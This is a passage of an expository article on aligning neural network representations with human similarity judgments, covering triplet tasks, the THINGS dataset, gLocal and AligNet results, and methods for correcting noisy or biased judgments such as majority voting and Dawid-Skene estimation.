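# Aligning neural network representations to corrected, expert or idealized human judgments

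## How human similarity judgments become a training target

A neural network that handles images or text encodes each input as a list of numbers, often several hundred long. This list, called a representation or embedding, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Photographs of two oak trees usually lie close together in that space, while photographs of an oak and a teapot usually lie far apart. The pattern of which items lie closer to which others is called a similarity structure. People have one too, at least in the sense that most of them would judge a wolf to be more similar to a dog than to a car.

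The two structures agree only in part, and ordinary training does little to bring them together. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out that a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes must keep the classes separable, but the training objective does not specify how the classes are arranged relative to one another. For example, it does not require tabby cats to lie nearer to other breeds of cat than to raccoons. The arrangement of such broad categories is a representation's global structure, while its local structure is which individual items are nearest neighbours.

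Representational alignment is the degree to which two similarity structures agree. To raise it, researchers collect similarity judgments from people and adjust the network until its own similarities reproduce them. There is some evidence that networks adjusted this way generalize better on later tasks. The alignment target is what the network is adjusted to match, either the judgments themselves or a structure derived from them. People make mistakes about similarity, and sometimes they all make the same one, so a network that closely matches their answers, the obvious target, will match the mistakes too.

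### Three items at a time

People can rate how similar two things are, say from 1 to 9, but one person's 6 may be another's 4. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives this as one reason to prefer triplets. Another is that people only have to compare the items in a triplet, so they don't need conscious access to a degree of similarity.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, reproduces some of these trials. In one, a person shown a ladle, a water bottle and a pug predictably picked the pug. In another that is harder to explain, a person shown a prune, nail polish and a diskette picked the diskette, and nobody can tell from that answer whether they paired the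 prune with the nail polish because of colour or something else.

In the other task, participants judge which of two items is more similar to a reference item. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports a small example with 30 words. Participants made 3,600 of these judgments, and the researchers used 90% of them to place the words in a three-dimensional space. Distances in that space predicted 75% of the remaining judgments, which was also the rate at which participants agreed with one another.

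The tasks provide slightly different information. Someone who picks the car as the odd one out among a dog, a wolf and a car judges the dog to be closer to the wolf than to the car, and the wolf to be closer to the dog than to the car. The choice does not show whether the car is closer to the dog or to the wolf.

In both tasks, the answer depends on which items are shown together. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, illustrate this with a tomato. Shown a tomato, milk and a table, people would probably pair the tomato with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, they may pair the milk with the wine instead. Shown a tomato, lipstick and a rock, they could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Zheng and colleagues treat this as an advantage,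 because comparing an object with many others brings out many of its properties, including ones that people would not think to list.

### The THINGS judgments

Much of the work on aligning vision models relies on one collection of odd-one-out answers, THINGS. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the full version, which contains 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people about 1,854 nameable objects. Each object was shown as a single photograph without a caption. The participants worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned ten cents for 20 trials and typically took just under three seconds per trial. The researchers told them to attend to the object and deliberately did not specify what makes something the odd one out.

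With 1,854 objects there are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the collection covers less than half a percent of them. It is usable because each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average, usually with a different third object each time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) still uses the data, scoring vision models against 4,578,093 of the triplets.

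To learn from such answers one needs a rule that connects similarities to choices. Zheng and colleagues introduced the one that Muttenthaler and colleagues later applied to networks. Write $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of items $i$ and $j$. The probability that a person keeps $i$ and $j$ together, and so rejects $k$, is

$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

This is a softmax over the three pair similarities. It exponentiates each similarity to make it positive, then divides by the total so that the three probabilities sum to one. If the similarities are 2 for dog–wolf and 0 for both dog–car and wolf–car, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1. Dog–wolf then gets a probability of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two pairs get about 0.11 each. Only the differences between the similarities matter, so similarities of 5, 3 and 3 would give the same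 result.

Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over the answers people gave. If a participant paired the dog with the wolf, the loss on that triplet is about 0.24. If the participant paired the dog with the car, the loss is about 2.24, and the training step pushes the dog–car similarity up and the other two down. If a hundred people judge this triplet, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each pair equals the share of people who chose it. The formula has no term for whether a choice was correct, so if 30 of the hundred paired the dog with the car out of carelessness, the best-fitting similarities give that pair a probability of 0.30.

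Zheng and colleagues used the rule to build a space from the human answers alone, giving each object a vector and taking the dot product of two vectors (multiply matching entries, then add) as their similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues started from existing networks and adjusted a linear transformation of their representations until the pair similarities predicted the human choices well. They measured alignment as the share of triplets in which the network's closest pair, measured by the angle between representations, was the pair the person had kept together. Random guessing would score one third.

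### Why the judgments are never wholly raw

Raw judgments here are those that ordinary participants give, with no correction beyond routine quality checks. Even these go through considerable processing before they become a training target.

Hebart and colleagues first checked the quality of the 5,517,400 answers they collected, and discarded 14.83% of them. They excluded workers who answered too fast in at least five sets of 20 trials, pressed the same buttons too repetitively, or reported more than three different ages. A set counted as too fast if more than a quarter of its responses took under 800 milliseconds and more than half took under 1,100. These rules are sensible, but they involve judgment. The team partly revised them along the way to balance data quality against the amount of data lost, and the speed cutoff treats very quick answers as inattentive, though they may sometimes be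 real first impressions.

Researchers then pool the answers of thousands of people. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the randomness in answers as a single quantity, although it comes both from individuals answering inconsistently and from different people answering differently. Hebart and colleagues gave the same triplets to many people and found that the most popular answer took about 68% of the choices on average. When they showed individuals the same triplets twice within a session, the two answers matched about 86% of the time. They call the second figure an upper bound, since only 16 to 20 trials separated the repeats and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap suggests that a fair part of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between people. The pooled target is therefore a composite that may not resemble any one participant.

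The third decision, and the least visible, is how to fit the answers to a space. Hebart and colleagues initially gave each object 90 numbers, none allowed to go below zero, and added a penalty that drives most of them towards zero. They ran the procedure 72 times from different random starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions. One of the researchers then named the dimensions by looking at them (plant-related, dessert and so on). A dimension in such a space can represent how much of a property an object has, and it can make two objects more similar or leave their similarity unchanged, but it can't make them less similar. Other methods make different assumptions about similarity, as Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) note of the procedures in common use in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*. Their own method assumes that similarity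 falls off exponentially with distance. Training a network directly on the triplets, without a separate space, still imposes assumptions, because the network's geometry determines which combinations of answers it can reproduce.

The choice of questions also matters. THINGS triplets are random, so the three objects seldom belong to the same narrow category, and Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that the answers therefore mostly concern broad categories. A target for telling one kind of finch from another would need different triplets.

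Researchers now also generate similarity judgments with models already aligned to people, so some training targets are even further from people's actual responses. *Variable codebook Levels* (Born, 2024) describes a set of human answers collected to check whether such synthetic judgments match human ones.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

Pooling many answers does reduce noise, which is error that averages out over judges, such as a slip of the finger, distraction or a misread photograph. Most triplets in THINGS have a single answer, so the averaging there works mainly across related triplets. A stray answer that pairs a dog with a car is outweighed by all the other trials in which people grouped dogs with animals. Pooling doesn't remove bias, which is error that judges share. If 60% of people misjudge a triplet for the same reason, asking ten thousand of them instead of ten only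 makes a wrong majority more likely.

Researchers usually check data quality by estimating a noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach given how much people disagree. Zheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 67.3%, and their model reached 63.7%. This check cannot detect bias that people share, because a mistake everybody makes counts as perfect agreement and raises the ceiling.

If people without medical training consistently group photographs of skin lesions by colour, but the disease depends on something else, a network that matches their judgments will place a dangerous lesion next to a harmless one of the same shade. There is fairly good evidence that something like this happens, though less for colour in particular. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) had 31 psychology students rate the similarity of pairs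 of lesions from 1 to 9 before teaching them any diagnoses. Pairs of one lentigo maligna melanoma, a cancer, and one solar lentigo, a harmless sun spot, averaged 6.69, while pairs of two such melanomas averaged 5.25. The students still rated lesions with the same diagnosis as more alike overall (5.57 against 4.24), so untrained judgments still have some value here. The melanoma figure rests on a handful of image pairs, and when choosing pairs with different diagnoses, the researchers favoured images that people were known to confuse.

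Roads and colleagues got a comparable result from a larger group. They asked 112 novices which of eight surrounding lesions looked most like a central one, used the answers to place 237 images in a similarity space, and found benign and malignant lesions heavily intermingled there. The nearest thing to direct evidence on colour comes from *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)* (Codella, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which trained one network on disease labels alone and others partly on a single non-expert's visual groupings. For a dark lesion, the disease-trained network returned a pale one among its three closest matches, which the paper presents as a clear failure to match human judgments of similarity. One annotator and one illustrative search do not establish a general pattern, but they suggest that pigment matters more in lay judgments of similarity than in a grouping learned from diagnoses.

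The students were asked how similar two pictures looked, and strictly speaking they made no mistake in answering. Their answers become errors once somebody uses the network to diagnose. The right answer in that task comes from a diagnosis, confirmed where necessary by a biopsy. The biopsy is then the label-giver, meaning the person, group or fact that settles what is correct in the network's eventual use.

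There are three broad proposals for a better target. Corrected judgments are those from which researchers have removed a specific distortion through task design, statistics or an outside criterion. One candidate distortion is the effect of the third item in a triplet. Expert judgments come from people with trained knowledge of the items, such as dermatologists for lesions. There is reason to expect these to differ from novices' judgments, since *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* reports that expert physicians matched patients on underlying medical features more often than novices, who tended to rely on surface features. Endorsed judgments are those a person would stand by after learning the facts and resolving the conflicts among their own answers.

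Corrected, expert and idealized judgments all move the training target away from ordinary people's answers. But Muttenthaler and colleagues improved generalization using ordinary people's answers, errors included, and that improvement was the main reason for matching human similarity judgments. Changing the target might improve generalization further, or it might remove some of the structure that produced the gains.

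## What a network gains from human similarity structure

The improvement that a network might lose under a new target is largely in learning from few examples. In few-shot learning, researchers fit a simple classifier on a trained network's representation, using a handful of labelled images for each class in a new task. How well the classifier sorts the remaining images depends heavily on the distances already present in that representation. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, give the example of a standard image classifier that places photographs of lizards close to some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds are similar. If somebody labels one lizard as an animal, a classifier working in that space will tend to extend the label to those plants and fruits. In a space where lizards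 lie near other animals, it will tend to extend the label to those animals instead.

### Agreement as the quality of a channel

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, theorize about why agreement with people should help. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist represents them so differently that he learns little from the demonstration. A network learning from human labels has a similar problem if its similarity structure differs from that of the people who wrote the labels.

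The theory uses triplet questions of the form "is A closer to B than to C?", and each answer carries one bit. Ten items give 360 such questions. The full list of answers describes a similarity structure without coordinates, so it can be used to compare a person with a network, or two networks of different sizes. Alignment is the share of questions that the two answer the same way. Two unrelated structures would agree on about half of the questions, since each question has only two possible answers.

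Suppose a teacher can see a new object and a student can't. The teacher can describe it only by answering triplet questions that relate it to objects they both know, and each answer lets the student rule out part of their own space. If the teacher's and student's similarity structures agree perfectly, the student needs at least on the order of $d \log n$ answers to locate the object, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of known objects. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 objects, that is about 100 answers, ignoring a constant factor.

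If the structures disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of triplets, an answer that is true in the teacher's space is false in the student's with probability $\varepsilon$. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a binary symmetric channel, which is information theory's standard model of a line that flips each bit with a fixed probability. The line's capacity, the most useful information it can carry per bit sent, is

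$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the student is about whether a given bit has flipped. The minimum number of answers rises to the order of $d \log n / C(\varepsilon)$. At 10% disagreement, the capacity is about 0.53 and the minimum rises from 100 answers to about 190. At 30%, the capacity is about 0.12 and the minimum is about 840. At 50%, the capacity is zero and no number of answers is enough.

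The capacity rises again once the line flips more than 50% of its bits. A line that flips 90% is as useful as one that flips 10%, provided the receiver reverses every bit. Class labels can be converted into triplets, so a network that needs fewer triplets also needs fewer labelled examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predict a U-shape, with few-shot learning best in networks that agree with people very often or very rarely, and worst in those in between.

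The theorem states that the learner further from 50% needs fewer answers, but its proof only compares lower bounds on how many answers each learner needs. A learner who needs at least 190 answers might need 1,000, while one who needs at least 840 might need only 850. Getting close to the lower bound generally requires a sender who encodes the message to withstand noise, and people who label photographs don't do that. The flips are also unlikely to be independent. If a network misplaces lizards, it does so every time, so asking about more lizards may not average out the error.

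The low-alignment arm of the U is harder to believe than the other. As Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge in their informal explanation, it needs a student who knows that most answers arrive reversed. A classifier fitted to a few labelled photographs has no step in which it could discover this and reverse them. A network that arranged images in a way unrelated to ours would be at 50%, at the bottom of the U. To reach the low-alignment arm, it would have to reverse our similarity judgments most of the time, for example by placing a dog nearer to a car than to a wolf.

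### The test on 491 networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image networks, all trained on the thousand-class ImageNet photographs. They measured alignment against more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people on six sets of images. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 1 to 80 labelled examples per class. The five most aligned networks did far better than the rest at every number of examples tested.

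They also compared groups of five on images chosen to be difficult for a network with ordinary ImageNet training. These are the percentages of images that each group classified correctly, with alignment measured by triplets:

| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks (ImageNet-A) | 44.56 | 18.35 | 29.99 |
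| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 54.27 | 41.80 | 50.16 |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 40.31 | 29.85 | 37.04 |

The middle group is the worst in every row, as expected if the relationship is U-shaped. Across all 491 networks, Sucholutsky and Griffiths squared each network's distance from the average alignment, so that unusually high and unusually low alignment both gave large values. This squared distance correlated positively with few-shot accuracy, even after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, and they estimate that alignment can predict about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy. For the difficult images in the table, the adjusted correlations were weaker, between about 0.15 and 0.24, which corresponds to at most 6% of the variation.

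This supports a U-shape, but the theory puts the bottom at 50% agreement, whereas the test puts it at the average alignment of the sampled networks. The high accuracy at low alignment may also have nothing to do with human similarity. Networks of the same design tended to cluster, and every network in the BEiT family combined very low alignment with high few-shot accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for good few-shot learning but not necessary.

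None of these networks had been adjusted to match people, so high alignment may not have caused their better few-shot accuracy. Pre-training on a larger collection of images raised both, so good training could explain the relationship. The relationship also weakened as the images in the task became less like those in the similarity judgments. It was strongest for CIFAR-100, weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits.

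### Changing the representation directly

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the effect of alignment directly, which a correlation can't do. They changed existing representations to fit the human answers from THINGS, then measured the effect on other tasks. Most of the successes were with CLIP, a family of networks from 2021 that learned to match images with their captions.

Their method leaves the network unchanged and replaces each image's representation $x$ with $Wx + b$, where the square matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fitted to the judgments. They compared three ways of choosing $W$ and $b$.

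The naive transform minimizes the loss on the human triplets plus a penalty on large entries in $W$. The penalty prevents overfitting, but it pulls $W$ towards zero, so the procedure does not favour keeping the original arrangement of images.

The global transform uses the same loss but a different penalty, which grows as $W$ departs from a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying by such a matrix scales the whole space evenly, so the relative distances between images stay the same. The fit therefore changes those distances only where this improves the match with human answers enough to outweigh the penalty.

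The gLocal transform, short for global-local, adds a term that protects neighbourhoods. For each ImageNet photograph, the original representation gives a set of similarities to all the others, and a softmax turns these into probabilities that are highest for the closest images. The new term rises when the transformed representation gives different probabilities. The full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - aI \rVert^2,$$

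where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is the loss on human triplets, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ is the neighbourhood term, $a$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how much local structure each transform preserved in a large CLIP network by checking whether each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. It did for 12.2% of images under the naive transform, 73.7% under the global transform and 76.3% under gLocal.

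The naive transform nearly erased the distances between some similar objects. In the original CLIP space, the otter and the warthog were 0.305 apart (0 means that two representations point in the same direction), and the transform reduced this to 0.006. Curry and scrambled eggs went from 0.303 to 0.005. Under gLocal these distances rose slightly, to 0.38 and 0.40, while unrelated objects such as a handcuff and a sugar cube moved much further apart, from 0.27 to 0.90. The collapse probably happened because a random THINGS triplet rarely contains several animals, so the loss rewards pushing animals together and away from tools, and hardly ever penalizes losing the differences among animals.

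The effects on other tasks were large. The table gives the share of THINGS triplets on which the network gave the same answer as people, the average accuracy with five labelled examples per class, and the average score on anomaly detection, where the network sees examples of one class and must flag images from outside it. All figures are percentages.

| Network and measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
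|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP (RN50): THINGS triplets | 52.78 | 59.92 | 59.89 |
| Five-example accuracy | 53.05 | 41.20 | 55.01 |
| Anomaly detection | 89.65 | 90.75 | 91.52 |
| Larger CLIP (ViT-L): THINGS triplets | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
| Five-example accuracy | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |
| ViT-L trained on two billion public image–caption pairs: THINGS triplets | 47.50 | 60.47 | 60.38 |
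| Five-example accuracy | 71.10 | 50.71 | 72.27 |
| Anomaly detection | 94.79 | 93.09 | 96.65 |

The naive and gLocal versions match the human triplets equally well, to within a tenth of a percentage point. But on few-shot learning, the naive version loses between 12 and 20 points, while gLocal gains one or two. We therefore can't tell from the score on human triplets whether a network has become more useful or much less useful. The naive transform did improve two of the three networks on anomaly detection, which mostly requires separating broad groups.

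gLocal helped most on tasks with broad classes. One of these, Entity-13, sorts images into 13 wide categories, and the examples used for fitting come from different subclasses than the test images, so a system might have to recognize poodles as dogs after seeing only other breeds. The larger CLIP network went from 65.34% to 71.94% there. On the hundred narrow classes of CIFAR-100 it gained less than a point, and the two CLIP networks trained on public image–caption pairs lost about half a point each.

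Four older networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs showed the same split more strongly. gLocal improved all four on Entity-13, in one case from 49.27% to 59.18%, but made all four worse on CIFAR-100, scene recognition and textures. It gave no overall benefit in anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack the concepts people use to organize objects. A linear transform could not add those concepts, because it can only rearrange what a representation already contains.

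To test whether the content of the human answers helped, or whether any gentle adjustment would have, the researchers replaced each person's odd-one-out choice with one of the other two items at random and refitted gLocal. The CLIP networks fitted to these altered answers did slightly worse than the originals and substantially worse than those fitted to the real answers. This is fairly good evidence that the content of the answers mattered.

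### AligNet

A linear transform is limited, and 1,854 photographs is a small set. In a November 2025 *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human answers to produce a much larger training set, AligNet, and then retrained whole networks on it.

The procedure starts with a teacher, a large image–text network called SigLIP-So400m, which the researchers transform linearly to fit the human judgments in THINGS. A single answer to a triplet doesn't show how much people would disagree about it, so the researchers fit a statistical model to all the answers to estimate the probability that people would choose each of the three pairs. They train the teacher to match those probabilities. A penalty like the one used for the global transform mostly preserves which images the teacher places near each other. The fitted teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out triplets, against an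 estimated ceiling of 66.67%.

The researchers then apply the teacher to ImageNet photographs that no participant compared. They sort the photographs into 500 clusters in the teacher's representation space and draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigns a probability to each of the three pairs in a triplet.

In the last step, other pre-trained networks, the students, learn to match the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each student's probabilities and the teacher's, and penalizes weights that move far from their pre-trained values. Some students had been pre-trained to classify images, others to write captions or match images to text, and others on images alone.

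All the students moved substantially towards human answers. The researchers also tested them beyond THINGS on Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out answers with separate triplets for broad and fine distinctions. On broad triplets, the students' agreement with human answers rose from 36.09–57.38% to 65.70–68.56%. This exceeds the 61.92% rate at which individual participants agreed with the majority of the others. The networks could exceed that rate because the researchers scored them against majority answers, which are steadier than any one person's. On fine triplets the gains were smaller, and one student, DINOv1, did not improve.

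Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the students' uncertainty tracked human hesitation more closely. On the broad triplets, the correlation between how evenly a network spread its probabilities and how long people took to answer rose from under 0.19 to around 0.5.

The main test of generalization was classification from one labelled example per class, on ten sets of images. Networks did better after AligNet than before it in 32 of 40 comparisons. Some gains were large, such as a 2.7-fold rise in the accuracy of one network, DINOv2, on photographs of pets. All the networks also improved on tests where the subclasses change between fitting and testing, and on the photographs in ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

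### How much of this comes from people

A student network often improves by copying a strong teacher, whether or not the teacher was trained on human similarity judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the AligNet preprint, by repeating their procedure with an unaligned teacher. Students of the aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 one-shot comparisons, an advantage the preprint describes as small but significant. A good part of AligNet's one-shot improvement therefore seems to come from copying a better network, with the human data adding a little.

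The human data mattered much more for agreement with people. One image classifier matched 34.92% of THINGS answers at the start, 47.47% after learning from the unaligned teacher, and 60.45% after learning from the aligned teacher.

There is some evidence that the human contribution to the data matters more than the teacher network's own for broad categories. The researchers infer this from the teacher's consistent improvement on the tests with changed subclasses after they retrained it on the triplets it had labelled itself.

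The AligNet researchers also trained one network from scratch using only AligNet triplets. It matched the students with full pre-training on two of the four tests with changed subclasses and came close to them on THINGS. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, against 56% for a pre-trained network of the same size. Human-like structure was enough for broad categorization, such as deciding that a poodle is a dog, but was a poor substitute for ordinary training in telling a thousand classes apart.

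The gain may also shrink as networks improve. SigLIP 2, the strongest newer student in the preprint, benefited less than its predecessor, though it still improved on most few-shot tests. On altered and difficult versions of ImageNet, AligNet made little difference to SigLIP 2 or made it worse. The original SigLIP students also lost a little on corrupted images and artistic renditions. CLIP, a weaker network, generally gained more than either. Separately, among networks trained as plain classifiers, larger ones gained more. With ten examples per class, the largest improved by an average of 8.3 points and the smallest by 2.4.

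The figures above come from networks released up to early 2025. The same preprint compared the students with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest general models. Gemini matched the majority on 61.3% of broad Levels triplets, well above most unadjusted vision networks but below every AligNet student. Several generations of general models have been released since, so these results don't show whether the gap persists.

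### Gains that depend on the kind of judgment

THINGS judgments are about what objects are. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) mainly used judgments of overall appearance. People chose which of two generated images looked more like a reference image. All three showed the same kind of thing, so the choice depended on layout, pose and colour. Networks fine-tuned on these judgments got better at counting objects, outlining them, estimating depth and retrieving pictures of a particular object, but worse at some tasks that involve classifying everyday photographs. In the paper's comparison, these judgments helped more than THINGS judgments did.

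This doesn't contradict the results with gLocal and AligNet, because the tasks differ. Counting birds requires a representation that keeps number and position. In their neighbour comparisons, Muttenthaler and colleagues noticed that the naive transform seemed to discard pose, colour and number, while gLocal kept them.

Closer agreement on similarity also doesn't make a network learn as people do. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had participants learn categories and numerical relationships from natural images over many trials, and used networks' representations to predict their choices. Three sets of human-aligned representations did not predict those choices consistently better than the unaligned versions. A network can get better at finding the right answer from few examples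 without getting better at predicting people's answers, which may be wrong. This is a minor problem for someone who wants a useful classifier, but it weakens the idea that the gains arise because the network has come to generalize as people do.

### The part that carries the gain

When a network learns to recognize kinds of things from a few examples, human judgments seem to help mostly through global structure, the arrangement of broad categories. Performance improved most reliably on tasks where a system must extend a label across a wide category. The network trained on AligNet alone did well on these tasks but badly at finer recognition. Comparing the naive transform with gLocal shows that the human arrangement helps only if the network's own neighbourhoods, meaning which images it places close together, are preserved. Those neighbourhoods came from ordinary training on images, captions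 or labels, and almost none of the THINGS answers concerned them.

Muttenthaler and colleagues list the flaws and contradictions in human judgment among the limitations of their work, and suggest that future methods might learn from people without imitating their imperfections. A correction that moved whole categories, for instance by separating food from drink, would change the part of the structure that seems to help. The experiments used hardly any human answers at the level of individual skin lesions, so they give little indication of whether correcting the order of those lesions would help or hurt.

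## Removing noise and known distortions from judgments

The least drastic way to improve an alignment target is to keep the ordinary participants and correct their answers. Researchers can combine several people's answers to the same question, or estimate and remove the bias that some feature of the task introduced. Each correction assumes something about how the answers went wrong, and if that assumption is false, the corrected target can be worse than the raw one.

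### Majority vote

A majority vote takes several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Suppose a triplet question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge errs 30% of the time, independently of the others. Five judges produce a wrong majority when at least three of them err, which has probability

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163.$$

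So five judges cut the error rate from 30% to about 16%, and eleven would cut it to about 8%.

The same 30% error rate could arise partly from shared mistakes. Suppose every judge makes the same mistake on a fifth of the triplets and errs independently 12.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still wrong 30% of the time, but a majority of five is now wrong on about 21% of triplets, and adding more judges can't bring that below 20%. Individual error rates don't show whether judges share mistakes.

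Voting also reduces the number of triplets a dataset can cover. The 4.70 million THINGS answers mostly cover a different triplet each. With five votes per triplet, the same number of answers would cover only about 940,000 triplets, and the results would not distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote unless the researchers kept the counts.

### Estimating the judges and the answers together

A vote counts every judge equally, although some are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, address this problem for patient records, where doctors make errors and the true answers are unknown. Their method needs only a table of which doctor gave which answer about which patient to estimate each doctor's error rate and the probability of each possible true answer for each patient.

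The procedure starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the vote shares. Treating that guess as correct, it counts how often each judge gave each answer when the truth was $c$, which gives the judge's error rates. It then uses those error rates to recompute the probability of each true answer,

$$P(z_i = c \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p_c \prod_j e_j(y_{ij} \mid c),$$

where $z_i$ is the hidden true answer for item $i$, $p_c$ is how common the answer $c$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is what judge $j$ said about the item, and $e_j(y \mid c)$ is the estimated chance that judge $j$ says $y$ when the truth is $c$. The two steps alternate until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" route to the estimates that make the observed answers most likely.

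Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C are right 60% of the time, on questions with two equally common answers. A gives one answer, and B and C give the other. A's answer gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the other gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore right with probability 0.8, although a majority vote would go against A.

It may seem odd that anyone could learn A's accuracy without an answer key. The information is in how often the judges agree. If two judges with accuracies $a$ and $b$ err independently, then

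$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

In the example, A agrees with B 58% of the time and with C 58% of the time, while B and C agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides of the three equations are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Solving for A's accuracy, $a$, gives $(2a-1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $a$ is 90%. An accuracy of 10% would also satisfy the equation, so the researchers must assume that judges are usually right.

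Now suppose B and C are still right 60% of the time but tend to make the same mistakes because they share a misconception. They might then agree with each other 82% of the time, while each still agrees with A 58% of the time. The same equations now give A an accuracy of 60%, and B and C an accuracy of 90%. The method has swapped the accuracies of the good judge and the poor ones, and this can't be detected from the three agreement rates alone. A majority vote would also fail to remove the shared error, but this method goes further by rating the people who share it as more reliable, so their answers count for more on every other item.

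The method also assumes that each question has one right answer, which is doubtful for similarity. Hoppe, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Human Preference aligned Tabular Similarity*, describe a manufacturer's database in which engineers may judge the similarity of parts by shape, production workers by how the parts are made, and purchasers by supplier. If one purchaser joins a panel of engineers, the method will give the purchaser a high error rate. It would probably also count some of the consistent differences between participants in THINGS as error.

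### A correction for position bias

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of the method to similarity triplets. In this public competition, systems decide which of two story summaries is more similar to an anchor summary in plot and themes. Twelve annotators judged 1,237 triplets, with at least two judging each one. The first two judgments matched for 831 triplets. The organisers obtained a third judgment for 208 of the others and left the remaining 198 out of the published set.

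The annotators chose whichever story came first about 58% of the time. The organisers' model accounts for this bias, but it simplifies Dawid and Skene's model by assuming that all annotators are equally accurate and all triplets equally hard. The organisers estimate that an annotator picks the right story 78% of the time.

Annotators chose the first story 58% of the time and were right 78% of the time. If the right story comes first in half of the triplets, they were right about 86% of the time when it came first and 70% when it came second. Two votes for the first story are then correct about 89% of the time, and two votes for the second about 96%, because annotators favoured the first story. The average over both cases matches the organisers' estimate of almost 92% for triplets where two annotators agreed. Where they disagreed, their votes roughly cancel, and the label is only as accurate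 as the third annotator's answer, at 78%. Weighting the two groups gives 89% for the published labels. Hatzel and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because their assumptions don't fully hold.

The organisers could have prevented much of the problem by showing the stories in opposite orders to the two annotators, so that a bias toward the first story would push them toward different answers. Instead, they showed both annotators the same order and shuffled the stories afterwards. Shuffling stops a competing system from scoring well by always choosing the first story, but, as the organisers acknowledge, it doesn't correct the labels. If both annotators chose the wrong story because it came first, the triplet is still mislabelled, and a network trained on it would learn the wrong answer.

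The 89% is also hard to interpret. The organisers re-examined triplets that most systems got wrong and found highly ambiguous stories rather than clear annotation errors. They concede that a single true answer doesn't fully capture such a task.

### The influence of the previous rating

Some researchers ask people to rate similarity on a numerical scale, as Jacoby and Kellman did with skin lesions. A person's rating then depends partly on what they have just rated. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, explain that people can't use a rating scale in an absolute way and that they rely instead on reference points from recent experience. A 6 after several 9s may reflect a different impression from a 6 after several 2s.

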